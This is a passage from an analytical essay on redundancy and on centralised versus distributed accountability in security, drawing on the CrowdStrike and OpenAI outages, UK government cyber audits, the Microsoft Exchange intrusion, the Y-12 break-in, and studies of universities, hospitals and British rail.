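Extra parts can also cause damage. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is 2.8 per cent. With four it rises to 3.9 per cent, because the added risk of an explosion is greater than the reduction in the risk that every engine will stop. Boeing used the same kind of reasoning, with far lower probabilities, when it gave the 777 two engines.

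A backup can also hide faults, including its own. In 1995 American regulators criticised the rudder control on the Boeing 737, which relied mainly on one sliding part and kept another in reserve. The reserve part moved so rarely that it could fail unnoticed, and the aircraft might then fly for a long time without a backup. Similarly, if the cluster's second monitor has not raised an alert for a year, the network may have been quiet, or the monitor may have stopped receiving logs months ago.

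Sagan's second reason is what he called social shirking, in which people take less care because they expect others to make up for it. Teams can do this because, unlike mechanical backups, they know about one another. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because somebody had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman suspected that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but he could not test this.

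The third is overcompensation, or taking bigger risks because a backup exists. Sagan applies this to the loss of Challenger in January 1986, in an article excerpted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. Engineers had worried that cold weather would stiffen the rubber ring sealing a joint in the booster rocket. After a NASA official reminded them that there was a second ring, four senior managers at the company that made the booster dropped their support for a delay, but the cold stiffened both rings.

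Sagan had no measurements of how much these effects reduce the value of a backup. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much the answer depends on the assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead let each extra guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level. As guards were added, the force became much more effective than it ever was in Sagan's model, then declined without collapsing. With a reduction of 5 per cent, it became almost perfectly effective and stayed that way. Bunn recommended measuring the effect in mock-attack exercises designed by people outside the guard force.

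If two groups each run a monitor and grow so careless that each monitor misses 20 per cent of events instead of 10, and a tenth of those misses still have a shared cause, both monitors will miss the same event about 5.2 per cent of the time. That is still better than one careful monitor, which misses 10 per cent. Two monitors lose their advantage only when each misses nearly 30 per cent. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, likewise found that redundant parts rarely fail independently, but that adding one generally still makes failure less likely. Sagan's warning is most serious where the extra safeguard can itself bring down the system.

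### Two protective systems that did the damage

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* describes how zirconium liners at the Fermi nuclear plant, an unnecessary precaution against a meltdown, blocked enough coolant to cause a partial one in 1966. Protective measures also caused two outages in 2024, but these spread much further because a central team had sent the same change to a great many machines.

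#### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software watches customers' computers for signs of an attack. Part of the software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the entire machine. To keep up with attackers, the company sends out small configuration files that describe new signs to look for.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crash. In February 2024 the company added a new type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first rules sent to customers accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read a value there. On 19 July the company sent out a rule that required a particular value in that field. The program that checks new files passed the rule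 because it, too, had been written for 21 values. Falcon then tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed.

Microsoft estimated that the 2024 CrowdStrike outage affected 8.5 million devices, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026). These were less than 1 per cent of Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) reports that the outage disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency telephone lines, and that Delta Air Lines alone put its losses at about $500 million. Geller (2026) of Cybersecurity Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies at more than $5 billion. About 97 per cent of the devices were working again by 24 July, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*, and by 29 July CrowdStrike counted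 about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines online.

The company corrected the number of values, made the software check that a value exists before reading it, and began testing every new rule instead of only the first of each type. It also started releasing these files to a small group of machines first and let customers choose when and where to install them. The last two changes matter most for a shared system because other mistakes will get past the tests, and a mistake that reaches only a few machines at first can be caught before it causes a worldwide outage.

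Microsoft has since announced that other companies selling security software for Windows would have to release all updates gradually and monitor the effects. On 17 November 2026, its platform for running security products outside the kernel became generally available. CrowdStrike is among the companies that have worked on it. Moving products out of the kernel will take time, and IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* points out that a faulty security program outside the kernel can still freeze, slow the machine down or apply the wrong rules. Specialists also told Geller that software outside the kernel may react too slowly to stop a malicious program and is easier for an attacker to switch off.

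The courts have not yet made CrowdStrike bear much of its customers' losses. In January 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit by its shareholders but let them try to amend it. Reuters reported that he had earlier dismissed a suit by airline passengers, who were appealing, and that Delta's suit was continuing in Georgia. According to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*, the passengers lost because a federal law on airline deregulation overrode their claims. A practical weakness of relying on damages to protect a shared system is that people can suffer a loss and have no claim against the company that caused it.

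#### OpenAI, December 2024

OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024 began with an attempt to make its systems more reliable. *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a new monitoring service that collected detailed measurements from hundreds of computing clusters. The clusters run on Kubernetes, software that assigns work to machines. In each cluster, a control plane manages the cluster and a separate data plane does the work customers see.

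The new service made every machine send resource-intensive requests to its cluster's control plane, and the larger the cluster, the more work each request took. The requests overwhelmed the control planes of the largest clusters. The data plane should have kept running, but programs on it relied on the control plane to look up one another's addresses. Machines kept copies of recent addresses, and as these expired over the next 20 minutes, programs could no longer reach one another. The delay also hid the problem while the rollout continued. OpenAI had tested the service on a trial cluster, but the fault appeared only in clusters above a certain size.

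Alerts reached OpenAI's engineers at 3:13 in the afternoon, and by 3:16 they knew that a new service had overwhelmed the control planes. They could not immediately remove the service, because doing so required those same control planes. They shrank clusters, blocked new requests and added capacity at the same time, until they regained enough control to remove it. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38, so all of OpenAI's services were badly degraded or unavailable for up to four hours and 22 minutes. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) compares this with Facebook's 2021 outage, in which the failure also broke the tools that engineers would normally have used to repair it.

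OpenAI promised phased rollouts that would check the health of the control planes, deliberate tests with bad changes, emergency access for engineers, faster restarts, and a data plane that could keep running without the control plane. Fifteen days later it had another long outage, which OpenAI's *High error rates for ChatGPT, APIs, and Sora* attributes to a power failure at a cloud provider's data centre. OpenAI had copies of its databases in other regions, but it could not switch an entire region over to them by itself because the switch required manual work by the provider's staff.

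### One unit can answer for several separate safeguards

These outages are mainly evidence against connecting everything to one technical system, rather than against central accountability. Accountability was widely distributed among CrowdStrike's customers. They were thousands of separate organisations, and many had their own security staff and somebody who answered for the result. This did not protect them, because they all depended on the same file. OpenAI was a single company, and its hundreds of clusters failed together because one change reached all of them within half an hour.

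| | One technical system | Several separate systems |
|---|---|---|
| One accountable unit | One team installs the same monitor on every machine | One team runs two monitors that share as little as possible |
| Several accountable units | Each group answers for its own machines, but all install the same supplier's monitor | Each group chooses and runs its own monitor |

The remedies were also mostly technical. CrowdStrike still writes the detection rules, and OpenAI did not propose handing its clusters to separate teams. Both companies set out to stop a single change from reaching every machine at once, and OpenAI also wanted its engineers to have access when the normal route failed. This is close to Perrow's advice to divide a system into units with monitored links, which a central authority can follow. The central halt system that OpenAI has since built needs the same care, because it is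 of little use if an outage locks out its operators.

One accountable unit may even be better at keeping safeguards separate. Downer describes two ways engineers try to make redundant parts fail independently. They can let isolated teams design the parts and hope that the designs differ, or a single authority can require different approaches, for example by making each team use a different programming language. Isolated teams often arrive at similar designs anyway, because their members have similar training and work from the same description of the problem. Two research groups that choose monitors independently may both buy the market leader. A head of computing could require one monitor to read the machines' logs and the other to watch network traffic from outside, and could forbid anyone from updating both on the same day.

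She could also find out how often both monitors miss the same events. A group that studies only its own monitor may learn that it misses 10 per cent of events, but not which of those the other monitor also misses. To find that out, somebody has to run the same test attacks against both and compare the results, and a person accountable for the combined miss rate has a reason to do so. She should not expect the monitors to be completely independent. Downer cites experiments in which different designs were safer than identical ones but less safe than truly independent parts would have been. She can also demand only the differences that she has thought of.

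The remaining danger is that both monitors depend on the head of computing. If she thinks a kind of attack is unlikely, she may leave it out of the instructions for both. If she loses a fifth of her budget, both may be cut back in the same week. She may also drop one monitor to save money, especially after a quiet year. Landau's and Ostrom's arguments are strongest here, because a second monitor with a separate budget, run by someone with different opinions, does not depend on her being right.

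## What have official reviews of government and cloud security found?

Official reviews can test these arguments against real failures, because investigators have access to documents and witnesses that outsiders do not. British auditors examined a federated arrangement with a weak centre. An American board examined Microsoft, a single owner that had ample money but failed to keep intruders out of its customers' email. Investigators also studied a break-in at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons site where one contractor employed the guards and another maintained the cameras.

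### A centre that could not follow up

*UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the British government consists of roughly 465 bodies, each with its own leaders, budgets and systems. Under a January 2022 strategy, the Government Security Group, part of the Cabinet Office, set security standards for these bodies. Departments were accountable for meeting the standards and for the agencies and public services they oversaw. The government aimed to be "significantly hardened" against attack by 2025 and to have the whole public sector able to withstand known attack methods by 2030.

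In *Government cyber resilience* (2025), the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, checked the government's progress. Until April 2023 the central group let departments assess themselves, and estimated from their answers that 25 per cent of government organisations met the minimum standards. It then introduced GovAssure, a scheme in which independent reviewers verify each department's assessment. In the first year, 35 departments assessed 72 systems that they considered critical to their most important services, and reviewers checked 58 of them. The results showed weaknesses in basic tasks such as keeping track of equipment, watching for intruders and planning how to respond to them. The group told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high.

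GovAssure did not cover legacy systems, which are outdated but still in use, because many of its recommended controls would not apply to them. In March 2024 departments reported at least 228 such systems. They rated 63 of these red, meaning that serious problems were likely and would be damaging, and they had no fully funded plan to fix 120 of the systems. Nobody at the centre of government knew in detail how vulnerable the systems were, or whether departments had cut them off from the rest of their networks.

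In 2021 the government announced £2.6 billion for cyber security, of which £1.3 billion went to departments for security and dealing with legacy systems. But after January 2023, some departments sharply reduced their security programmes to pay for other priorities. Varian's model predicts this when part of the loss from an attack would fall on others, but the auditors did not test that explanation. A department short of money might cut security even if it expected to bear the whole loss itself.

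The central group had trouble keeping track of all this. When it set up a cyber directorate in November 2022, about 32 per cent of the posts were vacant. In April 2024 it asked departments to start writing plans to carry out the strategy, but it did not ask for regular progress reports. By January 2025 it had not given departments a plan for the whole of government, so they did not know what they had to do or by when. Some did not understand how responsibility for managing incidents was divided between the group and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority.

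The auditors also blamed the departments. Many departments' senior boards had no member with digital or cyber expertise, and some departments were reluctant to tell others about their incidents. One in three cyber security jobs in central government was vacant or filled by temporary staff. A stronger centre could have demanded more from these departments, but many had too few people to do what it asked.

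In May 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee followed up the audit. According to Computer Weekly's *Government will miss cyber resiliency targets, MPs warn* (2025), the committee wanted the Cabinet Office to strike a better balance between supporting departments, holding them to account and doing more itself. SC Magazine UK reported that the committee also said departments had not given security enough priority. The committee asked how the Cabinet Office would help departments' most senior officials to improve accountability, including by appointing experienced security chiefs.

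### What the Government Cyber Unit may decide

Before the government published its answer, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, moved responsibility for government cyber security to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Civil Service World's *DSIT takes on responsibility for government cybersecurity* reports that he wanted to integrate it better with the Government Digital Service. In its *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), DSIT admitted that the 2030 target could not be met and that responsibilities for cyber risk were unclear at all levels of government. The plan created the Government Cyber Unit, headed by the government's chief information security officer.

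The plan divides risks into two kinds. Government-wide risks, such as attacks by foreign states or a flaw in software that many departments use, are too severe or complex for one organisation to manage. DSIT's permanent secretary, its most senior official, owned these risks, and the Unit managed them on their behalf. All other risks belong to the organisation they mainly affect, and its accounting officer, usually its permanent secretary, is personally accountable for them.

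| Matter | Government Cyber Unit | Department and its accounting officer |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Sets mandatory policy and checks compliance | Decides how much risk to accept within central limits |
| Central services | Commissions them and may make proven ones compulsory | Uses them, but still answers for its own security |
| Weak systems | Can send experts to help | Remains responsible for fixing them |
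| Incident in one department | Supports, and may send specialists to check the response | Directs the response |
| Incident across government | Leads the response, working with the NCSC | Carries out its part |
| Agencies and public services | Usually works through the department that oversees them | Answers for their security as well as its own |

The Unit's power over a department that falls short is less direct. A Technology Risk Group, which DSIT's permanent secretary was to chair, holds accounting officers to account and can take a case to the Civil Service Operations Board. The board also decides how much cyber risk the government as a whole will accept. The plan's chapters on accountability, services and incident response give the Unit no explicit right to disconnect a department's system or cut its budget. As in King's intermediate arrangement, the Unit's real authority therefore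 depends on how those above it, in this case the board, respond when a permanent secretary refuses.

The Unit's money goes mainly to things that are cheaper to do once for everybody. Michael Brunton-Spall, its deputy director of cyber services, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026) that the central investment of more than £210 million would establish the Unit and pay for shared services, support for departments and coordination of incident response. Departments remain responsible for replacing legacy systems, and the minister urges them in the plan's foreword to invest quickly. The £210 million is about a sixth of what departments received for security and legacy systems in 2021. In the example of the university and the hospital, the Unit can order the hospital to update its scanners and lend it an engineer, but the hospital still has to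 buy the new scanners.

### What has changed since the plan?

The clearest improvement comes from a central service that gives no orders. The vulnerability monitoring service scans the internet-facing systems of 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 kinds of weakness, tells the right organisation how to fix each one, and follows the case until it does. A government press release of February 2026, *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*, gives the results:

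| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix weaknesses in internet addresses | 50 days | 8 days |
| Median time to fix other weaknesses | 53 days | 32 days |

The backlog of critical address weaknesses also fell by 75 per cent. The repair times are measured from the alert, so they show that organisations acted faster once told of a weakness, but not how much sooner anyone discovered it. There was also no comparison group of public bodies without the service, although the fall from 50 days to 8 is large enough that the service probably had a real effect. Repairing an address record often only requires changing a setting. Repair times for other weaknesses improved less, which suggests that clear instructions help less when the repair is harder. The scans also do not replace legacy systems.

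Breandán Knowlton-Hung, a deputy security chief in the civil service, drew a broader lesson from the service when he spoke at a conference in September 2026. "A mandate is permission to direct. It isn't the ability to make change happen," he said, according to Poireault. The 2022 strategy had assumed that departments would comply once the centre issued standards, but many lacked the staff, budgets or suitable systems to do so. He called the new approach "polycentric governance", an idea Ostrom developed for shared resources. The centre would build services that people wanted to use and reserve firm authority for the few risks where one failure could harm everyone.

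That sounds softer than the mandated framework, with targets and milestones, that Brunton-Spall described in April. Both descriptions can be true if the Unit uses orders for shared risks and persuasion for everything else. Shared risks will be hard to separate from the rest, because an old system in one department can give an intruder a way into another. Knowlton-Hung said that departments' security scores were improving each year, but not fast enough to match the threat.

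Others doubted from the start that the plan was strong enough. *Britain Debuts Early Revamp of Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), from the defence think tank RUSI, quotes RUSI researcher Jamie MacColl, who saw more urgency but was sceptical that the measures and funding could make a difference. Work on legacy systems then fell behind schedule. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises a May letter from DSIT to the Public Accounts Committee. DSIT said it would need until autumn 2026, instead of January, to measure the costs of legacy technology and track the money for replacing it, citing limited resources and reorganisation.

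A much larger reorganisation followed in July, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026) reports that cyber policy and government digital services went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, while AI policy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, confirmed that the Digital Service was moving but named no new owner for the government-wide cyber risk that DSIT's permanent secretary had held. Work on the plan continued, and in August the Digital Service advertised for a head of government cyber implementation, according to Civil Service World's *Head of Government Cyber Implementation* (2026).

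Responsibility had therefore moved twice in little more than a year. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, called the break-up a mistake because DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up. She conceded that DSIT had struggled at first to influence other departments, but noted that the Digital Service had also struggled in the Cabinet Office. A central unit's formal powers are less useful if reorganisation leaves its staff unsure whom they work for.

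The autumn's incidents show both kinds of risk in the plan. In October, a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, led to 32 government services going offline, as LBC's *Streeting warns of 'increasingly sophisticated cyber attacks'* reports. The plan assigns this kind of common dependency to the centre. On 26 November the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits, detected an attack on its own systems and took several online services down as a precaution. It restored them gradually over the following week, while the NCSC and the Unit's coordination centre helped to investigate, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*. Regular payments continued, and DWP said early in December that it had no evidence of lost customer data.

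The department stopped its services on its own authority, as the plan intends, and had central help. We can't tell whether the plan improved the response from one incident whose cause is still under investigation. Ten days before the attack, the Lords committee that had questioned Brunton-Spall published its conclusions. According to ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*, the committee called the government's resilience plans outdated and asked for a dedicated cabinet minister for national resilience. Parliament would then have one person to question, but a minister without control over departments' spending would have many of the same difficulties as the Unit.

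### Microsoft had the authority and still failed

In May and June 2023, intruders whom American officials linked to China broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. They read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. This happened even though Microsoft owned the service, employed the engineers, could afford whatever security it wanted and did not have to persuade hundreds of independent bodies to act.

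*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is a report by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and private experts. The intruders had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to certify that a user has logged in, which let them forge their own proof of login. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let it work for business email too. According to the report, Microsoft still did not know how the intruders had got the key.

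The key should have gone out of use years earlier. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after a replacement caused a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active. Stopping the replacements protected the service's reliability but weakened its security, and because Microsoft was responsible for both, no outside body had to agree to the decision. Central accountability makes such choices possible, but whether they are good depends on the leaders' priorities.

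A customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion through an alert it had written to flag unusual access to its mailboxes. The alert used detailed logs that the department paid extra for. This supports Landau's case for overlap, since the second monitor was run by an organisation with its own reasons to look. Customers on cheaper contracts did not have those logs, so they could not have raised the same alert.

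The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that other large cloud companies used protections that Microsoft lacked. Like Microsoft, those companies owned and ran their own systems, so centralisation cannot explain Microsoft's failure, but it did not prevent it either.

The board's main recommendation was to make Microsoft's leaders responsible for improving security. It wanted the chief executive and directors to focus on the company's security culture and publish a plan with deadlines. It said the chief executive should hold senior officers accountable for delivering the plan, and the company should consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially.

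Microsoft started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024. Its chief information security officer now leads a governance council of deputies, each responsible for a division or a company-wide security function. The deputies work with the engineering teams, so Microsoft has added a layer of distributed responsibility while remaining the infrastructure's only owner. Senior executives review progress every week and the directors every quarter. Part of the executives' pay depends on security, and every employee's performance review covers it.

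The company later reported that by September 2024 it had appointed 13 deputies and put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the programme. In April 2025 it reported that five of its 28 objectives were nearly complete and that another 11 had made significant progress. It also said it had moved the signing keys into better-protected hardware and automated their replacement, which directly addresses the failure of 2023. In November 2025 it reported that more than 99 per cent of employees' accounts used a login method that resists phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away their passwords.

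These figures measure effort and coverage, not how many intrusions the programme has prevented. In July 2025 attackers broke into many organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first fix proved incomplete. The victims ran the software on their own servers, so the incident is a poor test of the reforms to Microsoft's cloud. The review board that had demanded those reforms could not assess them, because the Department of Homeland Security had dismissed the board's members in January. Microsoft's executives still answer to their directors, but customers have lost an official body that could question the company on their behalf.

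### Guards without cameras at Y-12

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee. They reached the building where the United States stores much of its highly enriched uranium, hung banners, painted slogans and hammered on the wall. A guard who drove up to investigate an alarm did not notice them until they approached his car. Guards inside the building had heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work.

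*Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12 National Security Complex* (2012), a report by the Department of Energy's inspector general, found that two contractors shared responsibility for security. WSI Oak Ridge supplied the guards, while B&W Y-12 ran the site and maintained the alarms and cameras. A camera that could have shown the activists at the fence had been broken for about six months, and false alarms were so common that guards had grown used to them. WSI's guards depended on this equipment but could not order B&W Y-12, which did none of the guarding, to repair it.

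The inspector general criticised the site for relying too much on extra patrols to make up for broken equipment. This resembles the overcompensation that Sagan warned about, because fixing a camera looked less urgent while a patrol seemed to cover the gap. Federal officials at the site knew about the repair backlog and would have to answer for it, but they believed they could no longer intervene because the government had adopted a system of oversight that relied on contractors to monitor their own performance.

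Within months the government put the guards under B&W Y-12, which then ended WSI's contract. This closed an obvious gap by making one company responsible for both the guards and the equipment. But the site also repaired cameras, reduced false alarms and retrained guards, which would have helped under the old arrangement too, so nobody can say how much of any later improvement came from putting one company in charge.

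### A semi-autonomous agency

The break-in added to doubts about the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons sites. Congress had created the agency as a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy after security scandals in the 1990s. Congress later appointed a panel to study how this arrangement had worked, led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral. The panel published its report, *A New Foundation for the Nuclear Enterprise*, in 2014.

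Formally, the agency's administrator took direction from the energy secretary, and other officials in the department had no authority over the agency's staff. But the department kept its own offices for matters such as safety and security while the agency built up similar ones, and both headquarters could make demands on the same laboratories and factories. The panel found that this made it unclear who owned the mission and who was accountable for it. Staff who were not accountable for the work could delay it, and the managers who were accountable could not always overrule them.

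The agency was therefore not independent enough to run itself, but too separate from the department for the secretary to run it. The panel proposed putting the work back under the energy secretary, rather than making the agency fully independent or moving it to the Defense Department. A director would have clear authority over the work and serve a long term. The panel also wanted the government to decide what the contractors should achieve and the contractors to decide how, since the two sides had increasingly confused these roles.

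Congress kept the semi-autonomous agency, so the panel's main structural proposal remains untested. The department and the agency tried to improve their working relations instead. Another expert panel, which Congress asked to follow the reforms, saw progress but pressed the agency to define measures for judging whether the reforms were working.

### Authority, money and the will to use them

The British and nuclear reviews describe central units that lacked the means to carry out their duties. The Government Security Group led a strategy while a third of the posts in its new directorate were vacant. Federal officials at Y-12 had staff on site but believed they could not step in. The NNSA's administrator had legal authority, but other offices weakened it in practice. Thompson's example of the director of American intelligence is a similar case.

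These organisations lacked different things and needed different remedies. Clearer rules about which headquarters could overrule the other in the American nuclear programme would have let officials at Y-12 order a repair. British departments had vacant jobs, and more money would have helped them. Neither remedy would have solved the other problem. Microsoft had both the authority and the money, but the people who controlled them did not care enough about security. Its case also suggests that somebody outside the central unit should be able to find out when it is failing, which raises the separate question of who pays for the checks.

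### Reviews start from failures

Most official reviews follow a failure, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose that 80 shared systems have divided authority and 20 have a single owner, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure this year. On average, four systems with divided authority and one with a single owner will fail. Anyone who reads the five reviews will find divided authority in 80 per cent of the failures, even though it made no difference to the risk. The 76 systems with divided authority that did not fail will probably not be reviewed.

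Investigators also know the outcome when they look for causes. Almost any large organisation has vacancies, overlapping duties and delayed repairs, and after a disaster these look like its causes. Some of them will be. At Y-12 in Tennessee, the link between the broken camera and the slow response is easy to follow, but the link between the NNSA's place in the Department of Energy and the hole in the fence is much less direct and much less certain. To test it, investigators would have to visit sites where different contractors supplied the guards and the cameras and the cameras worked.

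This weakness affects some reviews less than others. The Augustine-Mies panel also studied successful organisations, including the office that runs the US Navy's nuclear reactors, whose director has unusually clear authority and serves for eight years. That gives some support to concentrated authority, but the panel chose its examples because they performed well, and the naval office also differs from the NNSA in its mission, staff and history. The National Audit Office examined critical systems across 35 departments, whether or not they had been attacked, so its findings of weak security do not rest on a selection of failures. However, all 35 departments worked under the same divided arrangement, so the audit could not show whether a different one would have done better.

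## Do measured comparisons show that central control is safer?

Reviews that start from failures are biased, and researchers can avoid that bias by counting failures across many organisations, including those that had none. Few have done so, and not all of them studied the same kind of centralisation. The most direct evidence in favour of central control comes from American universities. The longest record of a move away from central control comes from Britain's railways, which the government split up in the 1990s.

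### Universities that decide centrally

In *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing*, Liu, Huang and Lucas followed American universities and colleges over four years. Those that made their computing decisions centrally had fewer breaches than those that left them to departments. The final version covered 504 institutions, according to Maryland Smith (2020), the business school where two of the researchers were professors.

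Central authority appeared to help most where a university used many different platforms, applications and suppliers, and less where its systems were alike. This roughly fits Varian's weakest-link model, in which a central unit adds little when the members are similar, although members with similar computers may still have different costs or priorities. The link between central authority and fewer breaches was also strongest in public universities and in those that did a lot of research. A small private college with one kind of computer has much less reason to expect centralising to reduce breaches.

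The study did not assign universities to centralised or decentralised computing, so other differences between them may explain their breach rates. For example, a university with capable managers may both centralise its computing and install updates promptly, and the updates may be what keeps intruders out. Breaches were also uncommon. The study had 1,278 observations, each covering one university in one year, and only one included two reported breaches.

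The study measured who made decisions about computing in general, not who answered for a breach or who could disconnect a department. Liu and colleagues also found fewer breaches at universities that paid outside companies to handle their security, after correcting for the fact that universities choose whether to outsource. A university can therefore make decisions centrally without employing a central team to do all the work.

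### Hospitals in the middle of a merger

A merger brings two organisations under one owner, which makes it a possible test of centralisation. Clement (2023), in *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, matched American hospital mergers with the breaches that hospitals reported to the federal government between 2010 and 2022. She looked at the year before and the year after each deal closed. Her comparison group was hospitals whose own mergers would close at least two years later, because hospitals that never merge may differ in other ways.

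About 6 per cent of merging hospitals had a breach, compared with 3 per cent of those still waiting to merge. After allowing for differences such as size and profitability, Clement estimated the increase at 4.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three points. The increase was clear among the buyers but not among the hospitals they bought.

Combining two computer systems explains only part of this. Hackers caused most of the increase, and much of it came before the deals closed, when the hospitals were still running separate systems:

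| Probability of a hacking breach | Hospitals merging later | Merging hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the deal closed | 0.14% | 1.41% |
| Year after the deal closed | 0.38% | 1.19% |

Clement attributes the increase to hackers attracted by news of a merger, since a hospital that can afford to buy another can probably afford a ransom. Lawyers preparing for the sale might also have made hospitals report breaches they would otherwise have hidden. But more than a third of the reported increase before closing came from ransomware, which locks up a hospital's files and is hard to hide.

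The year after a merger closes is better evidence about consolidation itself. Staff were then moving records, passwords and access rights between systems, and the risk of hacking was about three times that of the comparison group. This supports planning the changeover carefully, but it does not show that a hospital group remains less safe once the changeover is complete. Clement found similar results when she extended the period to three years after closing, but integrating hospitals' systems can take that long, so those results may also reflect the changeover.

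The same pattern appears outside health care. Among 5,072 public American companies between 2004 and 2021, those that made more acquisitions had more data breaches, especially when the buyer and the target were in different lines of business. Again, this compares companies that were changing more with those changing less, so it provides little evidence about the arrangement they ended up with.

Research on 445 American groups of hospitals from 2009 to 2017 comes closer to answering that question. Groups with more complicated services, technology and governance had more breaches, but a common platform for sharing patient data reduced the problem. Gallaga's *'Good Complexity' Can Make Hospital Networks More Cybersecure* quotes one of the researchers, Hüseyin Tanriverdi, as recommending added technology "as long as it gives structure to information flows". The benefit came from replacing informal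 exchanges with a shared system, which a group could build without moving every security decision to its headquarters.

### When dispersed agencies report fewer incidents

An earlier study by Pang and Tanriverdi (2017), *Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government*, seems to favour distribution. It compared security incidents at 24 American federal agencies from 2012 to 2015. Agencies whose staff worked in many states reported fewer incidents than agencies concentrated in one place, and so did agencies with a wider range of functions.

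Their measure of dispersion is one minus the sum of the squared shares of staff in each state. An agency with all its staff in Washington scores 0, and one with staff split equally among ten states scores 0.9. The score measures where staff work, which King distinguished from who controls them. An agency can have offices in fifty states and a single security chief who gives orders to all of them.

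Pang and Tanriverdi suggest that attackers prefer agencies that keep their valuable information in one place. If so, the lesson is to store that information in separate places, which a central unit could do as well as anyone. Pang and Tanriverdi also found fewer incidents at agencies that had moved old systems to commercial cloud services, where one company protects the systems of many customers. Dispersed staff and concentrated operations were both associated with fewer incidents, so these results cannot support a general case for either centralised or distributed control.

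The dispersed agencies may have reported fewer incidents because they noticed fewer, rather than because they were safer. An office far from headquarters may have nobody looking for incidents.

### The railway that Britain took apart

British Rail ran the country's track, signals and trains until April 1994. The government then divided it into about 100 organisations and privatised them, as Andrew Evans of Imperial College London describes in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (2007). Railtrack took over the track and signals, other companies ran the trains, and engineering contractors maintained the track.

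This raised new questions about who should set safety rules. Evans also wrote the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), which describes the first arrangement. Every company had to produce a safety case, a documented argument that it could operate safely. The public regulator approved Railtrack's safety case, and Railtrack approved those of the train companies, which were also its customers. By the end of the decade, this approval role looked inappropriate for a commercial company, and in 2000 the regulator took it over.

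#### What investigators found at Hatfield

On 17 October 2000 a train from London to Leeds derailed near Hatfield at about 115 miles per hour. The crash killed four people and injured 70, according to the North Mymms History Project (2023). A rail had broken on a curve, and investigators pieced together more than 300 fragments of it.

Railtrack had overall responsibility for the track, but the contractor Balfour Beatty maintained it. BreakingNews.ie reports that the rail already had cracks at or near its surface, had been proposed for replacement, and had been inspected by eye in the week before the crash. Railtrack also used ultrasound to look for defects, but its methods did not seem to be designed for this type of crack.

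The final report on the Hatfield crash, which the rail regulator published in July 2006, strongly criticised Balfour Beatty for failing to manage inspection and maintenance, according to the trade magazine Building. In HSE's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board*, the Health and Safety Executive, then the safety regulator, also listed responsibility for managing and maintaining the line among the issues related to the crash's root causes, so investigators did not treat the contractor's work as the whole problem.

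The contractor had not hidden the problem from Railtrack either. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Hatfield report* says a separate industry inquiry found evidence that Railtrack knew of cracks two years before the derailment. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Track record* reports that two months before the derailment, the economic regulator, Tom Winsor, expressed alarm at the rise in broken rails and found that Railtrack tolerated large numbers of defects. At least some of the people who could have had the rail replaced therefore knew enough to worry about it.

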